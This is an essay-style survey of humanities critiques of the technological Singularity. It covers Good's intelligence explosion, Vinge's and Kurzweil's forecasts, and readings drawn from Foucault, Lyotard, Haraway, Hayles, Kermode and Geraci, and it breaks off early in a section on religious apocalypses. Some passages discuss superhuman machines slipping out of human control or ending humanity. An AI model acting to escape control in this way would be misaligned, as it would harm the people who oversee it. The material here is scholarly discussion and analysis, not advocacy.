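# Humanities critiques of the Singularity: reading the intelligence explosion as a story of apocalypse and salvation

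## The Singularity story and the words critics use for it

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Its best-known mechanism is the intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly design better machines, each generation faster than the last. Since the 1980s the prediction has spread through novels, popular science books, conference papers and the public statements of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who make the prediction expect an end to disease and death, while others expect the end of humanity.

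Scholars of literature, religion and culture recognise an old plot in writing about the Singularity. A limited or corrupt world ends suddenly, and a perfected or ruined one follows. Readers need to know something about the Singularity story itself to judge the scholars' interpretations, and four people did the most to put that story together.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The mechanism comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. There would "unquestionably"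 be an explosion of intelligence, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The technology site Gizmodo called this a "simple and elegant proof", which is too generous. The first step of the loop almost follows from the definition. People built the machine, and it designs better than people do, so it can improve on itself unless no better machine is possible. Later steps also require that the design problem not get harder faster than the designers get cleverer. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, so an unlimited number of generations fits into two years. If every redesign takes a year, new generations arrive at a steady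 rate. If each takes twice as long as the last, the process almost stops. Good's definition is compatible with all three cases.

Good answered one objection, which B. V. Bowden had raised on British television in 1962. Bowden said that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could "fairly probably" build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. Much of the argument depends on this guess about cost. He also thought it more probable than not that engineers would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

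### Von Neumann's remark and Vinge's essay

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article for the mathematician, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed, Ulam wrote, to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the remark in a single sentence, which does not mention thinking machines.

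Von Neumann did worry about technology in general. His 1955 *Fortune* essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, described a world in a "rapidly maturing crisis" because technical progress had outgrown a globe too small and too poorly organised to hold it. He also came close to Good's mechanism in a 1949 lecture, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lukeprog's (2012) timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI. He said that above a critical level of complexity, automata could build others more complex than themselves, and that the process could become "explosive". Ulam's sentence does not link this idea to the singularity. Later authors made the remark sound firmer than it was. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, printed Ulam's words as von Neumann's own, and the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, wrote that von Neumann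 "forecasted" the event.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to the intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Summaries often list three, probably because they combine some of the routes, as the literary critic Phillip Stephens (2015) did in *The Technological Singularity* when he put computers and networks together under AI.

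Vinge based his date on the steady improvement of computer hardware. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how the Singularity could fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware would fall short of the brain by many orders of magnitude, performance curves would flatten in the early 2000s, and no computer system would ever wake up.

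Vinge's main addition to Good was the claim that we would have no means of predicting what superhuman minds do. Humans outpaced natural selection, he argued, because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads instead of waiting many generations for results. Minds that ran such experiments faster and better would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science fiction writers had already felt this limit as an "opaque wall across the future". He also rejected Good's idea of a docile machine, arguing that a superhuman mind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He didn't think a ban could work, because any country that forbade the research would only give the advantage to someone else.

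### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars would buy in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He explained this trend by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his account, each stage of an evolving process supplies tools that make the next stage come sooner, and success attracts resources that speed up the process further. When one method reaches its limit, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, another replaces it. Kurzweil applied this law to everything from the first cells through DNA and the human thumb to the computer, and concluded that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade.

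On that basis he promised 100 years of progress, measured at the 2001 rate, in 25 years, and about 20,000 years of it in the twenty-first century. Crediting each decade with the rate reached at its end reproduces both figures. The first decade yields 20 years of progress, the second 40, and half of the third another 40, for a total of 100. Ten such decades yield 20,460. (A smooth doubling gives lower figures, roughly 67 and 15,000.) To illustrate this growth, he retold the fable of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Filling half the board takes a large field of rice, and filling all of it would take more than the Earth could grow.

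Kurzweil's arithmetic is easier to defend than his measure of progress. Anyone can check the price of computation, but progress has no unit, and Kurzweil himself chose the milestones that represent it. Stephens objects that this gives him a great deal of leeway in placing events on the curve, especially as he goes further back in time.

The dates became the best-known part of the theory. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls this merger the Singularity. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He does not always describe the Singularity as a single moment. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes it as a "future period" of change so fast that it alters human life irreversibly.

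### Three claims under one name

The Singularity story combines at least three claims. Good's is about a cause, a runaway loop in which machines will improve machines. Kurzweil's is about a rate, since he holds that technological change as a whole is speeding up and always has been. Vinge's is about a limit on knowledge, a horizon past which people now living can foresee nothing.

Any of them could be true without the others. A runaway loop needs only one sufficiently good machine, and could start after decades of stagnation in everything else. General acceleration doesn't require thinking machines. Von Neumann's remark didn't mention any, and Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have "normal progress" in mind. The horizon could arrive through Vinge's interfaces and improved brains without any machine redesigning itself. Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularise the word, rejects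 the horizon almost entirely. He wrote that the Singularity will look like a rupture to people with today's brains, but that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that we can already say meaningful things about life after it.

Eden similarly distinguishes superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, and holds that every careful account of a Singularity by the middle of this century combines all three. That may describe the literature accurately, but it also means the full prediction requires more to be true than any of its parts does. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts superintelligence and acceleration but rejects discontinuity. Evidence for one claim should therefore not count as evidence for another. A falling price of computation gives some support to acceleration, but no reason to think the future is unforeseeable.

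Sources disagree about where the metaphor of a singularity comes from. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces it to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it has become infinite. Eden traces it to black holes, whose event horizon hides whatever lies inside. The mathematical version fits badly with Kurzweil's own curve, which is exponential. An exponential quantity, such as 2 to the power *t* or anything that doubles every decade, grows enormous but is finite at every date, whereas 1/(*T* − *t*) becomes infinite when *t* reaches *T*. The halving redesigns described above behave like 1/(*T* − *t*), with infinitely many generations by the end of year two.

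The claim that nothing beyond the Singularity can be foreseen also conflicts with any prediction of what follows it, including immortality or extinction. Vinge partly recognized this but still described minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves over very fast connections.

### One plot, two endings

Good had published a version of his argument six years earlier, in a research lecture for IBM titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He imagined a machine, costing perhaps a hundred million dollars, that engineers would use to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He wrote that whether this led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the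 aim of serving human beings. He expected the change to be abrupt, because a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near a critical size. He favoured simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because that would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

The hopeful and fearful versions of this story differ only in how it ends. In both, humans reach the limit of their powers, build a successor and lose control during a short transition, after which there is no going back. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building the machine early, and two pages later he allowed that the human race may become redundant. He suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, but added that it was uncertain whether the sign was positive or negative. Vinge wrote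 that the vision fits many of our happiest dreams from one angle and is a lot like his own worst case from another.

The optimists and pessimists have noticed how much they agree on. Organisers of public debates liked to pair Kurzweil with Bill Joy, the computer scientist who in 2000 called for abandoning some lines of research as too dangerous. Kurzweil disagreed with Joy's remedy but reports that he usually ended up defending Joy, because other people kept saying the technology was a century away. In Eden's account, stories of machine superintelligence tend to end in disaster and stories of enhanced humans in triumph. But Good thought machines alone could lead to either ending, and Vinge feared that amplifying individual humans would create "a rather sinister elite".

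Two people who accept the same mechanism but disagree about the machines' aims will tell the same story up to the point where those aims matter, so a shared plot does not by itself discredit either side. Critics are interested in how closely the plot resembles much older ones.

### Apocalypse, metanarrative, discourse

Some of the terms critics use for this comparison have narrower or broader meanings outside the university. In everyday English an apocalypse is a catastrophe, but in religious studies it is the revealed and imminent end of a flawed world, followed by a new one. The standard example is the Book of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, in which plagues and the fall of Babylon lead up to a new heaven and a new earth without death. By this definition, Kurzweil's optimistic book fits the term better than a film in which robots kill everyone and no new world follows.

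The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard used "metanarrative" to mean a grand story that claims to explain all of history and to justify present institutions. The usual example is progress. Someone draws on that story when they defend a new railway by saying that humanity has always moved forward and the railway is the next step. Stephens applies the term to Kurzweil's curve, which puts cells, thumbs and microchips on a single line leading to 2045.

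The French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault used "discourse" to mean the rules and practices that determine what people can say on a subject, who may say it and what counts as true. In a hospital, for example, a man can leave the ward when a doctor says he is fit for work, but not when another patient says so.

### The question the critics ask

Humanities scholars use these tools to ask what the Singularity story does, for whom, and why it takes its particular form. In *Technological Singularity*, Petr Mareš (2026) studies the idea as a myth of internet culture. He says that what matters is "not whether singularity will occur" but that the narrative shapes expectations. He thinks the narrative meets a need for meaning, hope and orientation, and he asks whether technology elites also use it as a pretext for their ambitions. Stephens looks to economics for the origin of the story's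 form and reads the Singularity as a projection of present-day capitalism.

These questions call for different evidence from the forecaster's. Engineering evidence is needed to judge whether machine design gets harder faster than designers improve, but it won't show who repeats the prediction, to which audience and with what result. Those are matters for historians and anthropologists, and they remain worth studying even if the prediction is correct. An astronomer may predict an eclipse to the minute, for example, and a historian can still ask why a king's priests announced it as a punishment. Inferring that a forecast is false because it resembles a religious story would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. Eden complains that dismissals such as "Rapture of the Nerds" commit this fallacy and close a debate about risk before anyone has had it.

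Few authors analyse the story without judging whether the prediction is true. Mareš sets the question of its truth aside, but also calls Vinge's thirty-year forecast "remarkably prescient" in view of ChatGPT.

By late 2026 the distinction is even harder to maintain. Leading laboratories publicly discuss AI that speeds up AI research, which is the beginning of the loop Good described, and their leaders have begun to call it the singularity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that humanity is in its "foothills". Outsiders can partly check these claims, which come from people whose companies need investors, customers and the goodwill of governments. These leaders also use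 the word loosely. Altman described one long exponential with no decisive tipping point, which fits Kurzweil's acceleration but not Vinge's wall, though an audience that hears "singularity" may well assume he meant the wall too.

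## Readings from literary theory: Foucault, Lyotard, Haraway and Hayles

When Sam Altman tells the public that the singularity has begun, few listeners can check the claim, so they have to judge whether he is the kind of person who would know. Literary theorists have tools for studying such judgements and the plots that make a forecast sound right. Most of these theorists were writing about other subjects (Michel Foucault about medicine and law, Jean-François Lyotard about scientific knowledge, and Frank Kermode about novels), so their ideas fit the Singularity unevenly.

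### Who may forecast, and with what evidence

Foucault (1972), in *The Discourse on Language*, starts from the hypothesis that every society has procedures for controlling what people say. Some exclude speech altogether. In medieval Europe, a madman's word counted for nothing in a court or a contract, though people might also take it for prophecy. Others limit who can take part, as when a profession guards its training and its secrets. A subtler procedure is commentary, in which scholars keep certain texts in circulation by explaining them repeatedly, and end up finding things there that nobody had written. Later authors did this to Ulam's one sentence about von Neumann when they turned it into a forecast.

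Foucault's best example is Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity his fellow biologists ignored. Mendel separated hereditary traits from the species that carried them and followed their statistical pattern over many generations. Biologists at the time did not recognise traits treated this way as an object of study. Thirty years earlier, the botanist Matthias Schleiden had denied that plants reproduce sexually. He was wrong, but in a way his colleagues could recognise and argue with. Mendel spoke the truth, Foucault says, but he was not "within the true". Foucault is asking which propositions people will treat as candidates for truth. He grants that the line between true and false propositions is not arbitrary, and he does not claim that truth is whatever powerful people say it is.

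The front matter of the best-known Singularity books shows some of the rules for writing about the subject. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) thanks sixteen "peer expert readers" for reviewing the science and gives each one's field, including nanotechnology, brain science, medicine, AI, military technology and entrepreneurship. One, Sherry Turkle, covers the social impact of technology, but none covers economics, history or government. Two more people, one of them Kurzweil's son, appear separately as "lay readers". Any popular science author would ask scientists to check the science, but this book also makes predictions about work, war and death, on which an economist or a historian would be as much an expert as a roboticist.

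The jacket of the 2024 sequel carries praise from the head of Microsoft AI, Google's "chief internet evangelist" and XPRIZE founder Peter Diamandis, who calls Kurzweil the "greatest oracle of our digital age". The publisher lists Kurzweil's inventions, his national medal and his post as an "AI Visionary" at Google, but inventing speech recognition takes a different skill from foreseeing how it will affect people. The publisher also says that dozens of his long-range predictions have come true. If that claim is accurate, it is the right kind of credential for a forecaster.

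Diamandis may not have intended it, but his word "oracle" fits Foucault's account of prophecy in early Greece. According to Foucault, a true prophecy came from a person with the right to pronounce it, and pronouncing it helped bring the event about. By Plato's time, people located truth in the content of a statement instead. A laboratory head's announcement of the singularity works partly like the older kind of prophecy, since it can attract the money and talent that make the prediction more likely to come true.

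The main evidence in this writing is a graph. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil plots how much computing power a dollar bought between 1939 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same amount, the points lie close to a straight line. He reports that a dollar came to buy about 11,200 times as much computation as it had in 2005. Foucault describes how a preference for things one can observe, measure and classify took hold in England around 1600. A line on a graph fits that preference far better than an argument about institutions does.

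In *To Write the Singularity*, an early thesis on the subject, Purgas (2005) calls this a regularity with no theory behind it. He writes that one might as well note that the sun rises every day and announce a Sun's Law, which would still be far from the system of Ptolemy. The comparison also helps Kurzweil, because the sun did keep rising, and computation kept getting cheaper for two decades after Purgas wrote. The graph gives less support to the claim that the improvement speeds up. A factor of 11,200 in eighteen years means a doubling about every sixteen months, whereas the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported in 2001 would have given a factor of about 260,000.

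Foucault would also have us look for what people in a field cannot say. Stephens thinks it is politics. He accuses Kurzweil of a complete negation of the social and political, and says that not one of the more than 600 pages of *The Singularity Is Near* is about how people will govern society. That is an exaggeration, since the contents list has entries on civil liberties, the divide between rich and poor, and government regulation. But the last two come in a late chapter of replies to critics, where inequality gets about a page and regulation about three, under the subheading "The Unbearable Slowness of Social Institutions". Kurzweil can discuss politics, but mostly as an objection or a delay. Stephens has a better point when he notices that Kurzweil takes for granted that business models will survive a rupture in human history and that intellectual property will still need protection.

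Failure is also hard to mention. Purgas looked into the All Species Inventory, a project to catalogue every species on Earth. It was promoted by Kevin Kelly, a writer who expects humans and machines to merge into something like a hive. By November 2002 the project was struggling for money. Purgas found no mention of this in Kelly's biographies and had to recover the project's web pages from Google's cache. When the site came back, Kelly called the episode a "major transition".

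Purgas also argues that predicting an unknowable transformation gives people a reason to oppose regulation. Environmentalists invoke the precautionary principle, which tells people to hold off on a new technology until they know its long-term harms. Technology enthusiasts reverse this principle and say that governments should hold off on regulating because nobody yet knows the benefits. Purgas documents this attitude well enough in Kelly, but it doesn't follow from the prediction, since Bill Joy accepted much the same forecast and wanted to abandon whole lines of research.

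### Genealogy against the straight line

Foucault's other tool is genealogy, a way of writing history. *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* (Foucault, 1977) opposes it to the search for an origin, a first moment that already contains the essence of everything that came later. A genealogist looks instead for accidents, errors and fights. Foucault follows Nietzsche in tracing scientific method to scholars' rivalry, mutual hatred and endless arguments.

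In Foucault's account, the eye served hunting and warfare before it served contemplation, and punishment has satisfied revenge, removed an aggressor, compensated a victim and frightened others. A historian who assumes that punishment exists to set an example will find examples being set in the earliest punishments and miss the other purposes. Foucault says that people who place present needs at the origin in this way persuade us that a hidden purpose was being realized from the start.

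Kurzweil's long history has this fault. It presents the first cells and the human thumb as steps towards the computer because his history ends with the computer. Most living species have survived without a large brain, and he leaves them out. Foucault also wanted genealogists to record what failed to happen. His example is Plato, who went to Syracuse hoping to guide its ruler but did not become Mohammed. A history of computing written this way would include machines that nobody built and methods that lost their funding, and it would look much less like a curve. Historians would have to trace the accidents behind the Singularity idea itself.

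These readings risk the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin. Foucault holds that an account of morality's origins has value as a critique once it stops being pious. That is fair when something is said to be natural or inevitable, because those are claims about history that historical evidence can refute, but an account of origins is not evidence against a forecast of microchip prices.

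### Lyotard and the six epochs

Lyotard wrote *The Postmodern Condition* as a report to the government of Quebec on how technology was changing scientific knowledge, and he used "metanarrative" in a narrower sense than many of his readers do. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that Lyotard's grand stories are stories about science, told to make it legitimate. A chemist can show by experiment that a compound is stable, but not that a society ought to value chemistry or pay for it, so the justification has often been a story. The book's introduction gives the example of the Enlightenment story, in which a hero of knowledge works towards universal peace.

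In *The Postmodern Condition*, Lyotard defined the postmodern as "incredulity toward metanarratives". He distrusted these stories for two reasons. He thought scientific progress had worn away belief in them, and he saw that people who use a story to justify knowledge soon have to use it to justify the institutions around it, so they rely on one plot to settle both what is true and what is just. Narrative, he wrote, was losing its great hero, its great dangers, its great voyages and its great goal. Some critics concluded that he did not believe in facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lyotard, his later work was more about how to think of justice once the grand stories have gone. He came to regret the book's fame and called it the worst thing he had written. He admitted that he had known very little about the science and had cited books he had not read.

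Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, which he described to Big Think as stages in the evolution of information. Information begins in atoms, in the epoch of physics and chemistry. Biology and DNA come next, then brains, then technology, and he places the present late in this fourth epoch. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence. He says this will require machines equal to people and nanotechnology small enough to put those machines inside bodies and brains. In the sixth, intelligence spreads into the rest of the cosmos and "the universe wakes up". His 2024 book opens with a chapter on how far through the six stages we have come.

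Kurzweil's book has everything that Lyotard thought narrative was losing. Its hero is information, which moves from each medium into a faster one. One chapter covers the perils, and the voyage is literally into space. In his epilogue, Kurzweil puts human beings back in the lead role, writing that "we are central after all", even though they appear only after billions of years and soon merge with their tools.

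Stephens calls Kurzweil's curve a "totalizing metanarrative" and complains that no gap in the argument changes its conclusion, because Kurzweil can call a step inevitable without knowing how it will happen. This is a fair criticism of the epochs but not of the dates, since Kurzweil will have been wrong if no machine matches human abilities by 2029. It is much harder to imagine an event that would show there were five epochs, or that brains belong in the same series as atoms.

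Kurzweil's history of the universe offers the kind of justification that worried Lyotard. One of his sections is called "The Singularity as Economic Imperative" and another "The Inevitability of a Transformed Future". If the universe has always been moving information into faster media, a chip company is continuing the work of evolution, and an official who delays it is obstructing a process older than the Earth. The graph of computing prices doesn't support this endorsement, because a trend doesn't show whether its result is desirable. Kurzweil does give separate arguments for welcoming the result, such as cures for cancer and heart disease, and readers can assess those without accepting his account of cosmic epochs.

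Kurzweil's success also counts somewhat against Lyotard's theory, which was partly a claim that people had stopped believing grand stories. Kurzweil's book, in which the universe wakes up, was a bestseller, which is evidence that many people still believed them. Purgas, meanwhile, calls the Singularity a symptom of the postmodern. He relies on the critic Fredric Jameson, who argues that postmodern thinkers look for breaks and sudden events instead of new worlds. The labels are loose enough for one critic to classify Kurzweil's work as a grand story of the kind postmodernism had supposedly ended, and for another to classify it as postmodern.

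### Haraway's cyborg

Donna Haraway, a biologist turned cultural theorist, published *A Manifesto for Cyborgs* in 1985 in answer to a magazine's call for thoughts on the future of socialist feminism. Many American feminists at the time saw technology as an instrument of male power and felt an alliance with nature. Haraway took up the cyborg, a creature part organism and part machine. She knew it came from the military and science fiction, but she thought it described how people already lived. Abigail Kluchin explains in *The Cyborg and the Golem* that Haraway believed three boundaries had broken down. Darwin had blurred the boundary between humans and animals, and machines that could regulate and design themselves had blurred the one between organisms and machines. Electronics had become so small and widespread that the line between physical and non-physical things was also no longer clear.

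Haraway was attracted to the cyborg because it lacks a proper origin. In the Christian plot, human beings begin in innocence, fall and finally return to wholeness. Haraway found the same plot in secular stories of progress and in some kinds of feminism. She placed the cyborg "outside salvation history". It was not made from mud, so it would not recognise the Garden of Eden, and it cannot dream of returning to dust.

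Kurzweil's 2005 book also features cyborgs, with the consecutive headings "We Are Becoming Cyborgs" and "Human Body Version 3.0". In his story, merging with machines repairs people and then preserves them. Haraway's cyborg is not rescued in this way, so it offers very little hope to readers who want to live forever. Istvan Csicsery-Ronay (1998), in *The Cyborg and the Kitchen Sink*, observes that this cyborg need not even keep a fixed body or identity, because the survival of its network matters more than its own.

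In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Haraway used the phrase "god trick" for the false objectivity of claiming to see everything from nowhere. She argued that all seeing happens from somewhere, through particular eyes or instruments, and that a claim is more trustworthy when the person making it can say where they stood. She also rejected relativism, because treating every view as equally good is another way to avoid standing anywhere in particular. A history that runs from the first atoms to a conscious universe looks like a clear example of the god trick.

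Kurzweil does tell his readers where he stands, however. He opens *The Singularity Is Near* with his childhood. His parents had fled the Holocaust and sent him to a Unitarian church, where the children studied a different religion every six months. At eight he discovered the Tom Swift Jr. novels. He says that in every one, Tom and his friends, and often the whole human race, face disaster until Tom goes down to his basement laboratory and has an idea that saves them. Kurzweil says he still believes the moral of these stories, and he calls the faith he grew up with a "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". This candor makes it hard to apply the charge of a god trick to the whole book. But once he turns to the six epochs, he drops this personal perspective and gives the history of the universe the same plot as the novels.

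By the time of *Staying with the Trouble* (2016), Haraway was writing mainly about ecological damage. She rejected both a comic faith that technology would rescue everybody and the conclusion that the game was already over. She thought both excused people from the slow work of living with damage and repairing some of it. Her criticism closely fits the two endings of the Singularity story, since people who expect machines to cure everything and people who expect them to kill everyone may take equally little interest in near-term problems such as next year's water supply. It fits less well for someone who fears extinction and works to prevent it, because that person isn't resigned.

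Haraway's cyborg has dated. In *Donna Haraway’s Utopian Promise*, published in The Yale Review in July 2026, the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn asked why feminists don't feel more liberated now that Haraway's technological future seems to be arriving. A hybrid of metal and flesh shocked people in the 1980s. O'Gieblyn argues that generative AI has made the boundary between human and machine practically invisible, so crossing it is no longer very rebellious. She suggests the wraith as a better monster for the present, partly because deepfakes use women's bodies and voices against their will, and partly because of the hidden "ghost work" of people who label training data, some for two dollars an hour. Haraway had foreseen insecure work that flows in and out of the home, but gave few instructions for resisting it. O'Gieblyn now values her mostly for her ability to imagine a future with no obvious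 continuity with the past.

O'Gieblyn is less convincing when she contrasts that imagination with machine learning, on the ground that machine learning only recasts old stories. Training on old material does not confine a system to repeating it, any more than reading confines a novelist. She also writes that digital technologies "will soon transform our world beyond recognition", which adopts Vinge's idea of a wall beyond which the future cannot be foreseen, even though she is arguing against the technology companies.

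### Hayles and the mind without a body

The literary critic N. Katherine Hayles objected to the premise that a mind could leave its body and still be the same mind. She opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with a scene from *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who is awake. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that behaves exactly as the layer does, switches the program in and removes the tissue. It repeats this until the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer. Hayles wanted to know how an intelligent person had come to believe that this was possible.

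Hayles's answer goes back to the 1940s, when the engineer Claude Shannon needed to measure how much a telephone line could carry. He defined the information in a message by its improbability, leaving aside its meaning. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*, the average information is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. A fair coin gives one bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47, because its results are more predictable. These figures do not depend on the medium that carries the result. The measure suited engineers, and Shannon was careful about its limits. But at the Macy conferences, where scientists worked out the field of cybernetics, others began to treat information as something that moves between bodies and machines without being changed by either. The physicist Donald MacKay made a rival proposal that took account of what a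 message did to the person receiving it, but it was much harder to quantify and did not prevail.

Hayles calls this the story of how information lost its body. She insists that information must always have a material form, even if it can be measured the same way in every medium. She does not want to return to the old idea of the human, which took the self-governing individual as the measure of everything. She calls the view that drops this assumption "posthuman" and finds much to like in it. But she objects that Moravec keeps that individual, including his ownership of himself, and removes only the body. She would prefer a posthuman who uses information technology and accepts being finite. In a later essay, *Wrestling with Transhumanism*, she adds that transhumanists think mostly about the individual who enhances himself and too little about the society around him. She recommends science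 fiction, where writers have thought through the consequences for families and children.

A defender of Moravec can accept much of this. His patient still ends up with a body, since a computer is a material thing and could control a robot. To refute him, Hayles needs the stronger claim that thinking depends on details of the human body, such as hormones, guts and muscles, that no program could reproduce. That may be true, but neuroscientists would have to establish it, because a study of cybernetics conferences can't. Good's intelligence explosion also doesn't require anyone to copy a human mind, so Hayles's argument counts against immortality by uploading but not against the explosion.

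### Endings that move, and the end of death

In *The Sense of an Ending* (1967), a book about novels, Frank Kermode observed that a clock makes the same sound over and over, yet people hear "tick-tock". We turn the second sound into an ending, which gives the gap between the two a shape. Kermode thought we do the same with longer spans of time. Each of us is born and dies in the middle of things, and we make sense of the middle by supposing a beginning and an end.

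This helps explain why a missed date does so little harm to a prophecy. Kermode wrote that prophecies of the end can be "disconfirmed without being discredited". People redo the sums because they still need the shape that an ending gives. He also described a change in modern literature, in which writers stop expecting the end on a certain day and start to feel it in the present as a permanent crisis. Good and Vinge both gave dates, but Altman describes a singularity that is already under way and has no decisive moment, so a missed date cannot disconfirm it.

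Kermode's account does not fit everyone who predicts the Singularity. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045 for two decades, and forecasters who do move their dates may be responding sensibly to new evidence. Critics of the Singularity could more often use Kermode's test for telling a fiction from a myth. For him, a fiction is a tool for finding things out, which we drop when it stops working, and it becomes a myth when people forget that they made it.

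Purgas argues that the Singularity is an attempt to replace death, which has always been the one limit past which people can know nothing. Religion filled that space, then art did, and now engineers have set up a rival limit, an event with a predicted date. We cannot understand what lies beyond it today, but we may once we get there. Purgas thinks this misses what makes death important. Drawing on the philosopher Jacques Derrida, he argues that nobody else can die in my place, that this makes me irreplaceable, and that only somebody irreplaceable can be responsible to others. Communities also form around their dead. He concludes that abolishing death would remove the basis of ethics.

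Purgas reads Kurzweil as accepting that death has given life its meaning and expecting the Singularity to give it meaning instead. He thinks it is too easy to say that Kurzweil is simply afraid of dying, and he quotes Kurzweil's concession in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that death gives value to time. Kurzweil compares life without death to an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which a gambler finds that he never loses a bet, and discovers that he is in hell.

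The reading works for Kurzweil, who wrote a book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. It works much less well for Good, whose argument is about design, or for anyone who expects the machines to kill us. The philosophical argument also has a gap. People who never aged could still die in an accident, they would have more to lose, and nobody else could die in their place. Purgas would have to show that responsibility depends on dying within about eighty years, but Derrida gives no such limit in his argument.

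### Critics with a salvation story of their own

Csicsery-Ronay applied this way of reading to Haraway. His subtitle is *The Salvation Story of No Salvation Story*, and he says that she attacks myths of original wholeness with "missionary zeal". His best evidence is the end of the manifesto, where Haraway writes that we have all been injured and need to regenerate, like a salamander growing a new limb, and hopes for a "monstrous world without gender". Csicsery-Ronay asks how we came to be injured, and what there is to regrow, if there was never any wholeness. He adds that in the alchemical tradition the salamander passes through fire and stays whole.

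He also finds her much more precise about what is wrong than about what would be better. To explain why a cyborg would work for the common good, she falls back on "yearning", a word she borrowed from the critic bell hooks, and he doubts that yearning can explain mass political action. Readers who don't share his commitments can ignore his claim that her theory fails because it has no room for the spirit, but his question about the injury is harder to dismiss.

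Kluchin, then an undergraduate, noticed something similar by way of Jewish legend. Haraway singles out Nili, an enhanced woman warrior in Marge Piercy's novel *He, She and It*, and Nili's task is to rebuild Jerusalem. Kluchin doesn't think this undermines the cyborg as an idea, but she thinks Haraway would do better to rework the old myths openly than to claim to be free of them.

If the critic of salvation stories tells one too, the plot may be so deeply embedded in Western writing that nobody can avoid it. Or critics may be able to find it in any text about a better future, in which case finding it in Kurzweil means little. Suppose a critic detects the pattern in nine out of ten religious prophecies, and also in eight out of ten sober forecasts of pension costs or the spread of a disease. Finding it in a new text would then raise the odds that the text is a disguised prophecy by a factor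 of only 9/8. To learn more, critics would have to read sober forecasts in the same way and report how often the pattern was absent.

The readings are strongest where others can check their claims against the text. Anyone can count Kurzweil's expert readers, or see that his book spends a page on inequality and correct Stephens's claim that it spends none on politics. Close reading cannot establish how many people took the six epochs seriously, what they did as a result, or how fast machines will improve. Hayles comes closest to assessing whether a prediction is true, because Moravec's surgeon depends on a philosophical premise about minds, which can be debated before anyone builds the machine.

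## Comparisons with religious apocalypses

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the American scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) offered a testable version of the claim that Singularity writing resembles religion. He listed the main features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses and looked for them in popular books by Kurzweil and by Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose imaginary brain surgeon Hayles objected to.

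### Geraci's list

That article names three features: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that believers see the universe as split between good and evil. This helps explain the alienation, because people who see the world this way and conclude that evil is winning will feel that they don't belong. Geraci uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular science in which evolution and computers bring about the change that God brings about in the old texts.

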